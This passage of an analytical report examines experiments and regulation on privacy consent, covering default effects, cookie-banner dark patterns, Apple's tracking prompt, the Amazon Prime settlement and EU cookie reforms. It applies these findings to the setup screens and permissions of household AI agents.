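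The results also allow a rough estimate of how many shoppers each reading describes. The researchers assigned women to the groups at random, so the groups should be similar. If starting with a card never made anyone less inclined to keep it, about 10 percent of the women would have chosen anonymity from either starting point, and about 48 percent would have taken the extra $2 from either. The remaining 42 percent or so would have kept whichever card they were given.

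Both readings are therefore partly right about these shoppers. More than half seem to have had a preference firm enough, at a price of $2, to stay the same when the starting point changed. For the other two-fifths, the final choice mostly reflected what the researchers had handed them. No one could tell from a single shopper's receipt which group she was in, and a company can't tell from a click either.

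The experiment has clear limits. All the participants were women entering one of two clothing stores, the sum was small, and the people who would see the purchases were researchers. Acquisti and colleagues report consistent results from their survey experiments with other populations. Even so, the undecided group could be much larger or smaller for a decision about cameras in the bedroom corridor.

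### Solove's objection to both readings

Solove thinks there is no paradox to explain, because valuing privacy in general doesn't contradict giving up a particular piece of data. People who say in a survey that they value privacy are expressing a general attitude. When they hand over an email address for a discount, they are judging the risk of giving one piece of data to one recipient in a specific context.

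He also objects to treating any disclosure as a surrender of privacy. Privacy covers much more than secrecy, and a person who shares data with a company can still expect the company to keep it secure and not use it against her. A woman who lets an agent read her calendar to book a dentist appointment hasn't shown that she would be happy for an insurer to read it.

Solove is also dissatisfied with the opposing camp, which attributes people's behaviour to bias and manipulation and wants to remove these influences so that choices match preferences. He supports the effort but expects little from it, because he thinks even a perfectly rational person couldn't assess the risks. On this view, resignation is reasonable, and someone who has given up on privacy settings may still value privacy highly. He would rather the law regulated how organizations use, keep and transfer data than ask individuals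 to manage it.

This is a persuasive criticism of inferring from a click that someone doesn't value privacy. But by the same reasoning, a person's general values are weak evidence that a specific choice was a mistake, which weakens an argument on the other side. An account holder who tells a pollster that she worries about surveillance may still have meant to connect the thermostat. Informed consent concerns particular permissions, so neither evidence that she cares about privacy in general nor evidence that she gives data away for little in return elsewhere can determine whether her consent to one of them was valid.

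### Temptation or uncertainty

Cofone tried to separate two explanations for why people give data away, temptation and uncertainty, which predict the same behaviour. People may know that a disclosure is unwise but be unable to resist the immediate reward. Or they may not know how likely or serious any future harm is, so they give it less weight than a benefit they can see.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when people can choose when to decide. Someone who expects to be tempted should be willing to pay to commit herself in advance, like a gambler who leaves his credit cards at home, while someone who is uncertain should be willing to pay to keep her options open until she learns more.

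Cofone offered 357 Americans a Starbucks voucher. It was worth $7 if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or $5 if they kept these private. They could choose at once, or wait a week for an email describing the website before choosing. All the vouchers arrived on the same date, so nobody got a reward sooner by deciding sooner. Waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1 in one group, and choosing at once reduced it by $1 in another.

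| | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation. In the second group, 14.4 percent paid a dollar to keep their options open, while in the third, 10 percent paid a dollar to commit themselves to privacy. He gives more weight to the rise in the share who waited, from 21.8 to 60.8 percent, when an immediate choice became more expensive.

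Neither comparison is strong evidence. The first compares 17 people with 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the second, waiting paid a dollar more for the same choice, so people may have waited for the dollar rather than the information. When waiting was free, 78 percent did not wait. That may be sensible when the private information is a favourite coffee, but the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if the website were going to publish their doorway footage.

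Cofone argues that if people are uncertain, the law should give them clearer information and let them reverse earlier disclosures. More information about the trade-offs didn't help in the MIT experiment, which casts some doubt on the first half of that proposal. But a notice about trade-offs may leave the important uncertainty in place, because people still won't know what will happen to their data in five years. Other experiments show that information can work when it is hard to miss. Acquisti and colleagues cite a study by Janice Tsai and colleagues in which shoppers paid moderately more to buy from sites with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made that protection prominent.

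This suggests another explanation for why the German DVD buyers showed no preference at equal prices. They may not have cared what the stores asked for, or they may not have thought about it.

### What would separate the two readings

Repeated choices under different conditions could show whether a person has a settled preference. Suppose a company randomly varied the order of the permissions on its agent's setup screen, and a month later showed all account holders a plain record of what the agent had read and done. It would then ask them to choose their permissions again, with "keep" and "remove" equally prominent and neither preselected.

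If the two groups chose much the same permissions on the first evening and kept them after seeing the record, that would strongly support the revealed-preference reading. If they chose differently at first but similarly after a month, people would have a real preference that the original screen had failed to capture. If the groups still differed after a month, each favouring whatever it had started with, some people might have no settled preference for a company to discover, and it would be a mistake to call their acceptance a revealed preference.

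Such a test would also have to vary the stakes. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* observes that earlier experiments, including the MIT and gift-card studies, concentrate on who gets access to data and so largely miss how people feel about its later resale. These experiments also leave out what an agent might do with its access. For example, someone could be content to let software read her messages but object strongly to its answering them.

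Even if the revealed-preference reading were clearly right, it would settle only part of the question of consent. An account holder who would have accepted every permission anyway has lost little by not reading the screen, so there is good reason not to treat her as a victim. But being willing to accept the permissions is not the same as deciding to accept them. This matters when the agent does something she had never considered, because her earlier click doesn't show whether she would want it.

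## Experiments on opt-in and opt-out defaults

Researchers can measure how much of an acceptance rate comes from the preset by asking similar people the same question with different presets. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, did this with 277 members of an online research panel. Each member took a health survey and saw one of four versions, chosen at random, of a tick box about whether the researchers could contact them about further surveys.

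In the best-known comparison, 48.2 percent of people agreed to further invitations when they had to tick an empty box labelled "Notify me about more health surveys". When the empty box was instead labelled "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", only 3.7 percent ticked it, and the other 96.3 percent counted as having agreed.

These two boxes differ in wording as well as in default. The remaining versions used the same labels with the box already ticked, which lets us separate the effect of the wording from that of the default.

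| Label | No contact unless the person acts (opt-in) | Contact unless the person acts (opt-out) |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 48.2% | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | 96.3% |

When the wording stayed the same, switching from opt-in to opt-out raised agreement by 26 or 27 percentage points. The default therefore accounts for a little over half of the 48-point gap, and the wording for the rest.

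Johnson and colleagues then gave 235 other panel members a question with "Yes" and "No" buttons. The default again moved agreement by about 30 points. Some people saw a version with neither button preselected and had to answer before they could finish the questionnaire. Their agreement rate was close to the opt-out rate. People with more education or more years online weren't noticeably less susceptible to the default, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest difference.

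Defaults also affect decisions about money, which matter more than an invitation to a survey. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier study of car insurance in two American states. Drivers in New Jersey had a limited right to sue after an accident by default and could pay extra for the full right, while drivers in Pennsylvania had the full right by default and could give it up for a lower premium. About 20 percent of drivers in New Jersey and 75 percent in Pennsylvania ended up with the full right, although hundreds of dollars were at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways.

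### Why people keep the preset option

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep a default. The first is effort, since changing a setting means finding it, understanding it and deciding what to choose. The second is implied endorsement, where people assume that whoever designed the form chose the preset because it suits most users. The third is that the preset can become a reference point, which people treat as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. This probably happened with the gift cards at the shopping mall.

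The reason an account holder keeps a preset matters for consent. If she takes it for expert advice, she has made a decision of sorts, much as a patient does when following a doctor's recommendation. But an agent's maker, unlike a doctor, may have chosen the preset because it brings in more data. If she keeps it because the switch is three menus down, she may not have decided anything. If the preset serves as her reference point, she may have thought about the choice but reached a different answer than she would have with a different preset.

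### How large the effect is

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, this came to about 27 percentage points, close to what Johnson and colleagues found when they kept the wording the same.

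Results varied widely around the average. The default clearly increased uptake in 46 of the comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced uptake in two. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold their environmental preferences more firmly.

To see which mechanisms mattered, two trained raters scored how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger effort, endorsement and the reference point. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement or the reference point, but effort made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues caution against concluding much from the effort result, because effort hardly varied across the studies. It can vary a great deal outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box, but later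 required a notarized statement.

A household agent is a consumer product, often from a familiar brand, and its maker may label the preset "recommended". These features suggest a large default effect, but its size needs to be tested. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated Johnson and colleagues' yes-or-no experiment with 1,920 Americans and found no overall default effect. Agreement was 61.1 percent under opt-in and 60.5 percent under opt-out. They also repeated a 2003 experiment on organ donation, in which 42 percent had agreed under opt-in and 82 percent under opt-out. This time the figures were 62.5 and 73.5 percent, a difference about a quarter as large as the original.

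The wording of the survey question affected agreement far more than the default did. Almost 92 percent agreed when the label was "Notify me", but only 29 percent did when it was "Do NOT notify me". Many people may have pressed "Yes" beside the negative label because they wanted the surveys. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that confusion explains their results, since agreement was similarly low whatever the preset, but a confusing label could have lowered agreement in every version. They did not repeat the tick-box experiment, so the 48 and 96 percent figures still come only from the original study.

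### What an acceptance rate reveals

A simple model shows what a company can learn from such figures. Let *d* be the share of people who keep any default, and let *p* be the share of everybody else who want the feature. Then:

- acceptance under opt-out = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*
- acceptance under opt-in = (1 − *d*)*p*

Subtracting the opt-in rate of 48.2 percent from the opt-out rate of 96.3 percent gives a *d* of about 0.48. Dividing the opt-in rate by 1 − *d* gives a *p* of about 0.93.

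A company that has only ever used opt-out knows only the 96.3 percent acceptance rate. Based on that figure alone, *p* could be anywhere from 0, if everyone who accepted was merely keeping the default, to 0.963, if nobody keeps a setting just because it is the default. An announcement that 96 percent of customers have left a feature on is therefore very weak evidence that they want it.

But the estimate of 0.93 supports the view that most customers want the feature. If the model is right, the opt-in rate of 48 percent understated what people wanted, and almost half of them missed out on invitations that nearly all of them would have accepted. A privacy campaigner who cites a low opt-in rate as proof of opposition makes much the same mistake as a company that cites high participation under an opt-out default as proof of support.

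The 0.93 also depends on comparing two different labels. *p* is 0.65 for the "Notify me" boxes alone and 0.95 for the "Do NOT notify me" boxes alone.

The model assumes that people who keep the default want the feature as often as everyone else. The yes-or-no experiments allow a rough check of this assumption. When neither button is preselected, people who would have kept a default also have to answer. If the assumption holds, the share who agree should be close to *p*.

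| Experiment and label | Opt-in | Opt-out | Estimated *d* | Estimated *p* | Agreed with nothing preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, "Notify me" | 59.9% | 89.2% | 29% | 85% | 88.5% |
| Johnson and colleagues, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 76.9% | 33% | 66% | 70.8% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, "Notify me" | 88.6% | 93.1% | 4.5% | 93% | 93.4% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, "Do NOT notify me" | 33.6% | 27.6% | −6% | none | 25.3% |

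The estimates in the top three rows are within five points of the observed rates, a surprisingly close fit for such a crude model. The model fails in the bottom row, where it gives an impossible negative share of people who keep the default.

For a household agent the assumption could easily fail. The people who never find a setting may be those least at ease with technology, and they might object more than others if they understood the setting. If *q* is the share of default-keepers who want the feature, the share of all customers who want it is (1 − *d*)*p* + *dq*, which with the tick-box figures is 0.482 + 0.481*q*. Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share could be anywhere from 48.2 to 96.3 percent. Without the assumption, the two experiments together establish only that about 48 percent want the feature and about 4 percent don't. Some of the rest may have no preference.

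Johnson and colleagues also caution that their participants had already volunteered for a survey and were mostly happy to hear about more surveys. The 93 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many people would want an agent to read their email.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to ask before they track a person across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a move from opt-out to opt-in. The share of American iPhone and iPad users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6 to 17.9 percent, according to *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026).

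With those figures, the model would give a *d* of about 55 percent and a *p* of about 40 percent. But besides changing the preset, Apple replaced a setting that many people may never have noticed with a two-button question that interrupts them. This is closer to Johnson and colleagues' version with nothing preselected, although iPhone users can also block all such requests in advance. Johnson and colleagues' panel members mostly said yes when they had to choose, while iPhone users seem mostly to have said no, at least at first, so an active choice doesn't automatically favour either side.

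Current opt-in rates are surprisingly hard to establish:

- In 2021 the analytics firm Flurry found that 4 percent of American users and 12 percent worldwide were opting in, according to IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*.
- Another analytics firm, Adjust, put the overall rate at 25 percent in 2022, up from 16 percent in May 2021, as IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* reports.
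- Four years after the launch, AppsFlyer, which also sells analytics, had it at 50 percent worldwide, according to IT Brief UK's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking*.
- The marketing company behind Go Funnel's *Apple ATT Framework* puts it at 22 to 28 percent in 2026.

All four companies serve advertisers or app makers. They may also use different denominators, for example by including or excluding people who never saw a prompt because they had blocked all requests. The rate has probably risen since 2021, but these figures don't show whether a quarter or a half of users now agree.

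Advertisers and competition authorities objected to the wording of Apple's prompt. The prompt asked whether an app could "track" the user and offered "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Apple used a different screen to ask about personalized advertising in its own apps. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who noticed that Apple put the button for refusing at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps but at the bottom of its own.

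Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either Apple's prompt for its own apps or the prompt for other companies' apps. The prompt for other companies' apps reduced opt-in by 12.4 percentage points. This effect is substantial but much smaller than the 55-point fall in trackable users, so wording probably explains only part of that fall.

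ZAW (2026), which represents the German advertising industry, argues that Apple designed its wording to encourage people to refuse other companies and accept Apple. ZAW's members lose money when people refuse, but Germany's competition authority reached a similar view. The authority closed its case in August 2026 after Apple made binding commitments. PPC Land (2026) reports that Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and that app makers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their apps.

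Apple's redesigned tracking prompt arrived with iOS 27.2 in late October. Rijo (2026) reports in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* that the new version is the only one available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and is optional elsewhere in the European Union. It asks for permission to "link your app activity" with data from other companies, and the refusal button now reads "Reject".

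A competition authority can reasonably require Apple to treat its rivals as it treats itself, but equal treatment doesn't ensure that either screen informs people well. "Reject" is clearer than "Ask App Not to Track", which sounds like a request that the app could turn down. "Link your app activity" is more precise than "track", but people may be less likely to realize that it means watching what they do elsewhere. The five countries could usefully be compared with places where developers keep the old screen, though any difference might come from the longer explanations as well as the new words.

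Apps in the EU are now also allowed to ask again a year after a person's last answer, whether it was yes or no, unless the person has blocked such requests. But an app maker has little reason to repeat the question to someone who agreed.

### Choosing a default well

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized gentle "nudges" as a way to steer people, argue that defaults are unavoidable. Something has to happen when a person does nothing, so a designer might as well choose the option that serves people best. On this view, a default's influence on people is not a reason to object to it, because every alternative would influence them too.

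Johnson and colleagues recommend neutralizing the default by making people choose, which an online form can do by requiring an answer. But the wording of the question still influences the answer, and a household agent with forty settings would need forty questions, which few people would read carefully. It is more realistic to require an active choice for the few permissions that could lead to serious damage and to set defaults for the rest.

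For the rest, the default should depend on how much harm each mistake does, as well as on what most people would want if they understood the feature. Let *w* be the share of people who want a feature, *a* the harm to someone who wants it and goes without, and *b* the harm to someone who has it unwillingly. If the same share of people keep either default, opt-in does less harm when *wa* is smaller than (1 − *w*)*b*, which means that *b*/*a* must exceed *w*/(1 − *w*). If 93 percent of people want a feature, this threshold is about 13, so the feature should still start switched off if having it unwillingly is more than about 13 times as bad as wanting it and going without.

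Adjusting the heating by a degree is unlikely to reach that threshold. Sending email to strangers might, because nobody can recall a sent message, while a person who wants the feature can turn it on later. The loss from leaving a useful feature off shouldn't be underestimated, though, since someone who never looks at the settings may go without it for years.

The calculation is harder when several people live with the result. If 93 percent of people would welcome a camera in the corridor, and household members form their views independently, everyone would welcome it in only about 80 percent of three-person homes. About one in five of these homes would include somebody who objected. People who live together probably agree more often than that, but an acceptance rate doesn't measure how often, because it counts only account holders.

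If only the account holder can change the settings, her partner and son have to live with whatever she leaves in place, so they are also in a worse position than a customer who overlooks a switch. The harm to them should therefore count in *b*, which strengthens the case for leaving a shared camera off at first. But the most reluctant resident shouldn't decide everything, since one person could then block a leak detector that the others want. A designer could instead set defaults according to whose information a feature uses. For instance, the agent could start with access to the account holder's own calendar, while the corridor camera stayed off until the people it would film had agreed. Some features are hard to divide this way. A thermostat's record of when the house is empty concerns everyone who lives there, and the agent can't heat the house for only the people who have agreed.

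## Cookie banners and dark patterns

The experiments on defaults mostly compared simple forms with different presets and wording. A company that wants a particular answer can go further by hiding the option to refuse, repeating the question or phrasing it confusingly. Europe's cookie banners, probably the largest trial of consent by click, contain all of these dark patterns. Websites have asked most Europeans much the same question for years, and researchers have measured how the answers change with the design.

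### What European law asks of a banner

Cookie banners exist because of Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive. Since a 2009 amendment, it has required consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information from it. An exception covers what is strictly necessary to provide a service the person explicitly requested, such as remembering a shopping cart. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) traces the amendment to copyright owners who had been secretly installing piracy-detecting software on people's computers. The rule therefore covers more than cookies, and it may well apply to a camera or thermostat from which an agent reads data.

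Since 2018, consent to cookies has had to meet the GDPR's definition, and regulators have derived fairly detailed design rules from it. Refusing should be as easy as accepting. People must be able to agree to each purpose separately, so an "accept all" button is lawful only alongside those separate choices. The banner must also name every organization that will process the data. Britain's regulator has called a banner non-compliant if it emphasizes "agree" over "reject".

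In October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent to cookies. The case was against Planet49, a German company that had used such a box in its online lottery. The law firm HSF Kramer (2019) points out that the ruling applies whether or not the cookies contain personal data. The court also required sites to state how long their cookies last and whether third parties can access them. An account holder would want to know the same two things about an agent's permissions, but a list of scopes on a consent screen need not include either.

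### Pre-ticked boxes on a German website

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling et al., 2019) tested banner designs on 82,890 visitors to a German-language e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment when they saw the banner. In one comparison, the banner had a checkbox for each of four optional categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, and a single button to submit the choice. The boxes were all empty at first for some visitors and all ticked for others.

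The researchers compared their results with records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites. The table leaves out visitors who accepted only some categories or ignored the banner.

| | Accepted everything, boxes empty | Accepted everything, boxes pre-ticked |
|---|---|---|
| The German site | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| About 2,000 sites using Cookiebot | 5.59% of 1.1 million | 98.84% of 2.0 million |

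On the German site, 0.16 percent was two people. The Cookiebot figures are weaker evidence about the effect of the preset, because each website chose its own design and the sites may have had different visitors. But they make it unlikely that the German result was peculiar to one shop.

When Utz and colleagues showed visitors equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more people accepted than declined. The low acceptance rate when the four boxes started unticked therefore doesn't mean that almost nobody wants cookies, since someone who doesn't mind them may press "Accept" without bothering to tick the boxes. In both versions of the four-box banner, most people who responded seem to have pressed the button that dismissed it, and the preset determined what they had agreed to. As with the survey tick boxes, neither version's acceptance rate shows how many people wanted cookies.

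Highlighting the "Accept" button had a smaller effect than ticking the boxes in advance. On a banner whose only button was "Accept", 50.8 percent of phone users pressed it when it was brightly coloured and 39.2 percent when it was a plain text link. The banner's position mattered too. About 37 percent of visitors responded to a box in the bottom left corner, where it covered what they were trying to read, but only 2.9 percent responded to a bar across the top.

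### Hiding the refuse button

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues collected cookie banners from 680 of Britain's 10,000 most visited sites. All the sites used one of five common consent platforms, which are ready-made banner systems that sites buy. The researchers checked whether each site met three minimum conditions: it required an explicit act of consent, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance.

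Only 11.8 percent of sites met all three conditions. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or just visiting the site as consent, 56.2 percent ticked optional boxes in advance, and half had no "reject all" button. The 11.8 percent figure is an upper limit on compliance because it doesn't account for whether the banners explained things properly. Among sites that named the companies receiving data, the median number was 315. Where sites described those companies, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words per site, about half an hour's reading.

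Of the 80 sites that met the conditions, 73 used the same platform, Quantcast. Many website owners had probably accepted the defaults in their supplier's template. Shared templates could make enforcement easier, because correcting five of them would improve thousands of banners. A few companies may likewise end up supplying the consent screens for most household agents.

Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them consent pop-ups during their ordinary browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on a later page. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points.

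The sample was small, young and well educated, and the researchers had told participants how such pop-ups worked. A less prepared group might have been more susceptible. Participants consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. In 93 percent of cases they did not go past the first page. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, but participants rarely used the controls that would have made their consent specific.

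### Mild and aggressive pressure

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) tested how much pressure a company can apply before people resist. They told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, which the researchers had invented, and randomly varied what people had to do to decline it.

The control group could accept or decline. The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" beside "Other options", and people who chose the second faced further questions. The aggressive version also made them sit through screens of information about identity theft before they could leave. According to Deceptive Patterns, a website that documents such designs, people in the mild group were more than twice as likely as the control group to stay enrolled, and people in the aggressive group almost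 four times as likely.

All three groups started out enrolled, so the difference comes mainly from the obstacles and the wording rather than from the enrolment. Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques in a second experiment, which they added before publishing the article in 2021. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective.

The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not, so a company that uses mild pressure can gain customers without much risk to its reputation. Less educated people were also significantly more susceptible to the mild version, whereas Johnson and colleagues had found no noticeable difference by education for plain defaults. If both results hold generally, a regulator that banned only presets would leave in place the obstacles and confusing wording that disproportionately harm less educated people.

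### The same designs in an agent's setup

Each of these techniques could easily appear when someone connects a household agent. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Technique | How it could look during setup |
|---|---|
| Preset option | The switches for mail, calendar and cameras are already on |
| Obstruction | A large "Connect everything" button sits above a small "Choose later" link, which leads to a separate page for each account |
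| Repeated asking | After every task, the agent mentions that it could do better with access to the cameras |
| Misleading wording | The button that refuses camera access reads "No, leave my home unprotected" |

"Choose later" may be more misleading than it looks, because it could mean that the accounts stay disconnected until the account holder decides (opt-in) or that the agent connects them now and lets her change her mind afterwards (opt-out). A person in a hurry has no way to tell which is meant.

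A "Connect everything" button isn't necessarily a dark pattern, because some account holders want the agent to use all their accounts and a single button saves them time. A reasonable test, drawn from the cookie rules, is whether "Connect nothing" is just as visible and takes the same number of clicks. An agent that can't work without the thermostat could still ask for access to it separately.

None of the three studies isolates the effect of repeated asking, but simple arithmetic shows why it could matter. Suppose a woman doesn't want the agent to see her cameras, and each time it asks there is a 10 percent chance that she agrees by mistake or out of weariness. If her answers are independent, the chance that she has agreed at least once after *n* requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 percent after one request, 47 percent after six and 65 percent after ten. Her answers may not be independent,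 since repeated requests could harden her refusal. But if the software treats every "no" as temporary and the first "yes" as permanent, more requests can never lower the chance that she has agreed.

Unlike a cookie banner, an agent that talks can ask for consent while the account holder is waiting for something, and can adjust its wording to her previous answers. The banner studies tested fixed screens, so they may underestimate how much a persuasive conversation could influence consent.

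Counts of dark patterns depend heavily on the definition. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) examined 300 consent notices on news sites and found dark patterns in 297, according to the 2023 review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*. Utz and colleagues found steering in 57 percent of 1,000 sampled notices from 2018, but another 28 percent gave visitors no choice. A brightly coloured button and a refusal option three pages deep can both count as dark patterns, so a regulator would do better to measure how much a design changes people's answers than to count the sites that use dark patterns.

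### The Amazon Prime settlement

The largest American case, which concerned money rather than data, began in 2023, when the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other services. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and had knowingly made it hard for them to cancel. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) describes checkout buttons that completed a purchase without clearly indicating that they also started a subscription. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

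Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into a jury trial, agreeing to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither the company nor the two executives the FTC had also sued admitted guilt. Amazon maintained that it had always followed the law and that joining and leaving Prime were clear and simple. The case ended without a verdict, but the FTC had obtained company documents in which employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

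The settlement also bars Amazon from labeling the option to decline Prime "No, I don't want Free Shipping" and requires a clear button for declining. Amazon must disclose the price, the dates of charges and whether the subscription renews automatically. Customers must be able to cancel easily, by the same method they used to join. *FTC reaches historic $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon* (2025), a memo by the law firm Willkie, notes that the FTC's charges rested partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. That law requires a company to get a customer's "express informed consent" before charging for an online subscription that renews automatically.

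That is a much stricter standard than courts apply to ordinary online terms, where a conspicuous line beside a button may be enough. That standard and the settlement's cancellation rule could be quite demanding if applied to household agents. Someone who connected her mailbox by saying "yes" to a speaker would have to be able to disconnect it by speaking too.

The $2.5 billion may deter companies less than it appears to. Smith puts Amazon's subscription revenue for the previous year at more than $44 billion, so the sum equals about three weeks of that revenue. The refunds average about $43 per affected customer, roughly the price of three months of Prime. A company that expected regulators to take several years over such a case might still find unwanted enrolments profitable.

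### Whether enforcement improved the banners

European regulators have had some success against specific features of cookie banners. *Cookiescanner* (2023), which presents an automatic tool for checking consent notices, mentions a €150 million fine for Google over a banner that showed the option to refuse only after another click. Google then added a "Reject all" button for its users in Europe. The paper also says that websites "used to" provide pre-ticked boxes.

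But at first the law mostly increased the number of banners. Utz and colleagues cite measurements in which the share of popular European sites with a consent notice rose from 46.1 percent in January 2018 to 62.1 percent after the GDPR took effect that May, while the number of third-party services on websites barely changed. Nouwens and colleagues collected their banners just before the Planet49 ruling. By then the GDPR's preamble had explicitly ruled out pre-ticked boxes for more than a year, but over half the sites still had them, so the prohibition evidently had little effect before it was enforced.

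A well-designed button may also do nothing. Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos, as summarized by Nouwens and colleagues, found that 12.3 percent of 1,426 sites recorded consent before the visitor had made a choice. Similarly, an account holder who switches off an agent's access to her mail can see that the switch has moved, but not whether the access has ended.

These measurements date from 2018 and 2019, and banners may comply better now, but following the rules on form would not make consent informed. When Utz and colleagues surveyed visitors about their choices, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on the banner said they did so because it annoyed them, and 28 of 94 expected to lose access to the site if they declined. Very few visitors took part in the survey, so the proportions are unreliable, but people could still click out of annoyance or misunderstand what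 declining does even if the buttons were equally prominent.

Enforcement so far seems to have removed some of the worst designs, which helps people who want to refuse and can now do so in one click. There is much less reason to think it has made people who accept better informed.

### Refusing once for every site

The alternative is to let people decide once. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. According to PPC Land, a new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to accept consent or refusal through an automatic signal and respect the answer. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives a technical reason to prefer such signals. Websites store refusals in cookies, so people who regularly delete their cookies to protect their privacy also delete their refusals, and the banners return.

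The member states have since rejected the idea. Their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, deletes Article 88b, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). It would instead expand the list of purposes that need no consent, such as measuring a site's audience, and add two rules for the remaining banners. People must be able to refuse with one click, and a site must wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Commission had proposed a six-month wait.

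Over two years, a four-month wait allows six requests and a six-month wait allows four. If each request has the 10 percent chance of a mistaken "yes" assumed above, 47 percent of unwilling people would agree at least once under the four-month rule and 34 percent under the six-month rule. Either rule would still be better than asking on every visit.

None of this is law yet. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text. Countries would then have two years to put the cookie rules into national law. Parliament could still restore the browser signal, and Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that nineteen digital-rights groups have asked EU lawmakers to keep it.

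BEUC (2026), the European consumer organization, supports the signal because it would give people one consistent place to state their choices. IAB Europe, which represents online advertisers, and its allies argue that centralized consent tools would harm competition and that the proposal needed a proper impact assessment. Euronews (2026) reports that other critics fear the signal would create new gatekeepers. The worry is reasonable, since the company that makes the browser would control how the choice is presented. But *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes how Google, which makes the most widely used browser, lobbied against the signal. Google presumably expected to lose more advertising revenue than it would gain from being the gatekeeper.

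A signal also needs legal force. An earlier browser setting, Do Not Track, failed largely because websites could ignore it. California now requires businesses to treat a browser's opt-out signal as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data. The state's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027. The American signal can only opt people out of sales or sharing that would otherwise be allowed, while the European one could also have given consent. The EU has other tools against dark patterns. The Digital Services Act restricts them on online platforms, and in 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a broader Digital Fairness Act.

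A browser signal would suit cookies better than agents because most websites ask for much the same few things. An account holder could usefully tell every agent at once never to use her camera footage for advertising. But she would find it much harder to say in advance when an agent may give someone the gate code, because that depends on who is at the gate.

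## Amazon's Echo and settings changed after purchase

The maker of a connected speaker can use a software update to change how the device works years after the sale. The buyer's original acceptance then has to cover changes she hadn't seen when she agreed. Amazon has done this with the Echo, its line of smart speakers that carry out spoken requests through the voice assistant Alexa.

### The recording option that Amazon withdrew

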